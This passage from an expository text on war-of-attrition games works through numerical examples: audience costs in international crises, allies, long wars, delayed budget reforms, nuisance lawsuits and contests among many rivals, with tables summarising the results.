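After three months, state 1 would lose as much by backing down as by going to war, so from then on it would attack rather than back down. State 2 would lose only 3 by backing down but 6 in a war, so it would back down. State 1 can therefore win by waiting three months, and it has no reason to back down earlier. State 2 knows this and backs down at the start, when it loses nothing by doing so.

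This is the only subgame-perfect outcome, and the players don't randomise. Each state's threshold is the cost of war divided by its monthly audience cost, which is three months for state 1 and six for state 2. The state that reaches its threshold first wins. The value of the territory doesn't matter. As in the coin-toss game with costs of $5.99 and $6.01, a tiny difference determines the winner, but here the player with the *higher* audience cost wins, because only the loser incurs it.

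In Fearon's own version, each state knows its own cost of war but not its rival's, so crises can last for some time and end in war. The side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down.

Özyurt shows that this advantage can disappear. Suppose each leader has some chance z of being "resolved", meaning that they will not back down whatever the payoffs. Ordinary leaders then randomise, because each hopes to pass for a resolved one. The state with the higher audience cost has the advantage only if v/w, the prize divided by the cost of war, is greater than z/(1 − z). If the prize is 2 and the cost of war is 10, with audience costs growing by 2 and 1 a month as before, z must be below one in six for that state to have the advantage.

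| Chance that each leader is resolved | Who may back down at the start | Probability | Last date at which anyone backs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | state 2 | 40% | 5 months |
| 15% | state 2 | 10% | 5 months |
| 18% | state 1 | 41% | 4.6 months |
| 30% | state 1 | 35% | 2.3 months |

State 1's audience cost grows faster, so it is willing to wait only if state 2 is quite likely to back down in the next moment. Each month that state 2 holds out is therefore stronger evidence that its leader is resolved, and state 2 builds a reputation faster than state 1 does. When z is low, the crisis reaches state 1's threshold (here five months) before reputations matter much, but when z is high, reputation decides the outcome before then.

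A fixed audience cost for backing down, added from the beginning, always helps the state that bears it, but an audience cost that grows faster may not. Özyurt suggests that such a model could explain why leaders make public threats in some crises and not in others. For example, George H. W. Bush explicitly threatened Iraq in 1990, but US policy on Bosnia was vague.

These claims are hard to test because a leader who avoids backing down never faces the punishment for it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes continuing debates over whether voters punish leaders for backing down and over how researchers could find out.

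### Allies and long wars

An outside power can change the result by paying part of one side's costs. In the coin-toss game with a $12 prize, either player may win in equilibrium if each fight costs both of them $8. If an ally makes a binding promise to pay $3 of player 1's cost in every fight, player 1's cost falls to $5, below the threshold of $6, while player 2's stays above it. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is then (FF, QQ). Player 2 quits at once, so the ally pays nothing.

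A promise of $1 would leave both costs above $6, and either player could still win. If a second ally promised player 2 the same $3, both costs would be $5. Either player could still win, but both would now fight if the game reached stage 2, so an accidental fight in stage 1 would lead to a second one. Each player would then lose $4 on average, and each ally would lose $6.

An ally that cares mainly about being on the winning side can choose either rival, because whichever one it supports wins. Its decision may then have little to do with which rival is stronger or which one it prefers, and both rivals have good reason to compete for its support before the fight begins.

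In long wars, the sides also choose how hard to fight. Agastya and McAfee have in mind wars such as those in Vietnam and Algeria, where a large power fought a much smaller opponent for years. In their model, two sides push a front line back and forth. The side that makes more effort in a battle moves the line one step, and a side wins when the line reaches its opponent's end.

In this model, a truce depends on the sides being impatient. Suppose the ends are 20 steps apart, winning gives a payoff of 10 and losing a payoff of −5. If a payoff one battle later is worth 0.9 as much, there is an equilibrium in which neither side makes any effort while the line is between steps 8 and 12, because victory is too far away to be worth the effort. If the factor is 0.99, no such truce is possible, and the sides randomise their efforts until one of them wins.

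### Who pays for a budget reform

Governments sometimes let a large deficit continue for years although everyone agrees it has to end. A 1991 model by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen explains the delay as a war of attrition between two groups, such as workers and business owners. Each wants the other to accept the larger share of the new taxes needed to end the deficit, and both suffer from it in the meantime.

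Suppose the reform requires $100 billion in taxes and each year of delay costs each group $10 billion. If only one group gives in, it pays a share α of the taxes and the other group pays the rest. With α at 60%, the group that gives in pays $60 billion and the other pays $40 billion, so the prize for holding out is $20 billion. In general, the prize is (2α − 1) times the total taxes. If both give in, each pays $50 billion, which is the same as splitting the prize equally.

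The basic game's threshold, c = v, is at α = 55%. But the reform happens immediately in every pure subgame-perfect equilibrium both above and below that threshold, so these equilibria cannot explain the delay.

In the mixed equilibrium of a single round, each group holds out with probability v/(v + 2c). The 2 appears because the groups split the bill when both give in.

| Share paid by the group that gives in | Prize for holding out | Chance that each group holds out | Chance of no reform |
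|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | $10 billion | 33% | 11% |
| 60% | $20 billion | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | $60 billion | 75% | 56% |

Alesina and Drazen explain delay by private information instead. Each group knows how much the deficit hurts it but not how much it hurts the other, and each has a definite date at which it would give in. The group that suffers more gives in first. Here too, the expected delay is zero when the groups share the bill equally and grows as the split becomes more unequal. A country that could commit in advance to an equal split would therefore avoid the delay, though the groups might disagree about what counts as equal.

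### Lawsuits that are not worth taking to trial

A lawsuit can work like the games in which the two sides take turns. Rasmusen analyses "nuisance suits", which a plaintiff brings in the hope that the defendant will pay to avoid a trial. The plaintiff decides whether to sue and then makes a settlement offer. If the defendant rejects it, the plaintiff either gives up or goes to trial.

Rasmusen gives numbers for a version with a spiteful plaintiff, and we can use them for the other versions too. In thousands of dollars, filing the suit costs 3, a trial costs the plaintiff 14 and the defendant 50, and the plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning 100.

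A trial would cost the plaintiff 14 and bring in 10 on average, so the threat of one is not credible and the defendant rejects any offer. Filing would therefore lose the plaintiff 3, so the plaintiff does not sue. The defendant's legal costs are much higher than the plaintiff's, but they make no difference here because only the plaintiff has to be willing to go to trial.

The plaintiff's threat to go to trial becomes credible when the expected award exceeds the plaintiff's trial cost, which here means a chance of winning above 14%. The defendant would then pay up to the expected award plus the legal costs it would save by settling. If the plaintiff can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, raising the chance of winning from 13% to 15% raises the settlement from nothing to 65. At exactly 14%, the plaintiff is indifferent about going to trial, and both outcomes are equilibria.

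As in the earlier lawsuit example, the plaintiff can also make the threat credible by paying the lawyer a nonrefundable fee in advance. If the chance of winning is 10%, the defendant will then pay up to 10 + 50 = 60 to settle. A settlement of 60 would leave the plaintiff with 43 after subtracting the 17 already spent, and splitting the difference at 35 would still leave 18. In a footnote, Rasmusen reports that a New York court ruled such advance fees unethical, and complains that the judges did not understand game theory. Without these fees, the plaintiff in this example would have no credible threat, so the ruling might have prevented some nuisance suits.

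The defendant could respond in kind by paying its own 50 before the plaintiff sues. A trial would then cost it only the expected award of 10, so it would settle for no more than that. The plaintiff would lose 7 by suing, so it would not sue. Paying early saves the defendant money if it would otherwise have settled for 60, but not if it would have settled for 35. Rasmusen suggests this may be one reason large companies keep lawyers on salary.

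Spite can replace the advance payment. In Rasmusen's third version, the plaintiff gains 0.1 for every dollar the defendant loses. A trial costs the defendant 60 on average, which is worth an extra 6 to the plaintiff. Going to trial therefore brings the plaintiff 10 − 14 + 6 = 2 more than giving up, so the threat is credible. Any weight above about 0.07 on the defendant's losses would be enough. Both sides still prefer a settlement to a trial, and Rasmusen puts it at 30.91, the middle of the range they would accept.

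### More than two rivals

Bulow and Klemperer (1999) studied contests with many contestants, such as an industry with five firms and room for one, in which each contestant knows only its own valuation. According to Agastya and McAfee, they distinguish contests in which a player's costs stop when it leaves from contests in which players who have given up keep incurring costs until the end. The second kind includes battles over technical standards, where a firm that has accepted its rival's standard still suffers until the industry settles on one. If leaving stops the costs and there is only one prize, all but two contestants leave immediately.

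To see why, suppose three contestants remain and the one with the lowest valuation is about to leave. It can win only if both of the others leave in the next moment, which is practically impossible, so staying longer only adds to its losses. The same was true at every earlier moment, back to the start.

Levin solves the general case by assuming that a contestant who leaves keeps paying a fraction of the cost of staying until the contest ends. Suppose three people compete for one prize, each person's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and staying costs $1 a minute.

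| Cost per minute after leaving | Average time until the first person leaves | Average time the last two then fight |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| $0.50 | 25 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| $0.10 | 5 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

When leaving saves nothing, no one has a reason to hurry, and each person chooses a time to give up and keeps to it whatever the others do. As the cost after leaving falls towards zero, the first person leaves almost at once. In both cases, the person with the lowest valuation leaves first, so the prize still goes to the person who values it most.

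When the cost after leaving is exactly zero, the game has no symmetric equilibrium. Each player would want to leave immediately if their valuation were the lowest, but the players have no time to find out whose is lowest. This problem does not arise in the two-stage game, because with two players the first departure ends the contest and the cost after leaving never matters.

### Which uses need more than the two-stage game

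The table below shows the parameter that matters in each use and how much of the theory it takes to find the effect.

| Contest | Parameter | What changes at the threshold | What the analysis needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance suit | expected award compared with trial cost | the threat of a trial becomes credible | pure strategies, with moves in turn |
| Aid from an ally | the supported side's cost compared with half the prize | one of two possible winners drops out | pure strategies |
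| Crisis with known payoffs | cost of war divided by growth of the audience cost | the state that reaches it first wins | pure strategies, continuous time |
| Owner and intruder | the two valuations | the role that wins switches | pure strategies, plus mistakes to choose between them |
| Crisis with hidden resolve | chance that a leader will never back down | the advantage switches sides | mixed strategies |
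| Animals without roles | value of the prize | no threshold, but a larger prize means longer fights | mixed strategies |
| Budget reform | share paid by the group that gives in | delay begins when the shares become unequal | private information or mixed strategies |
| Many rivals | cost of waiting after leaving | at zero, all but two should leave at once | private information |

A student could solve the first two using only backward induction over a few decisions and the same tables as the basic game. The crisis with known payoffs uses the same argument in continuous time. Pure strategies are enough to describe a contest between an owner and an intruder if we already know which convention they follow, but not to explain the convention.

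The lawsuit model also needs private information to explain why some cases reach trial. In each of Rasmusen's three versions, both sides know the chance of winning, so the case ends with a settlement or no suit at all. Rasmusen considers incomplete information probably the most important reason why real disputes go to court.
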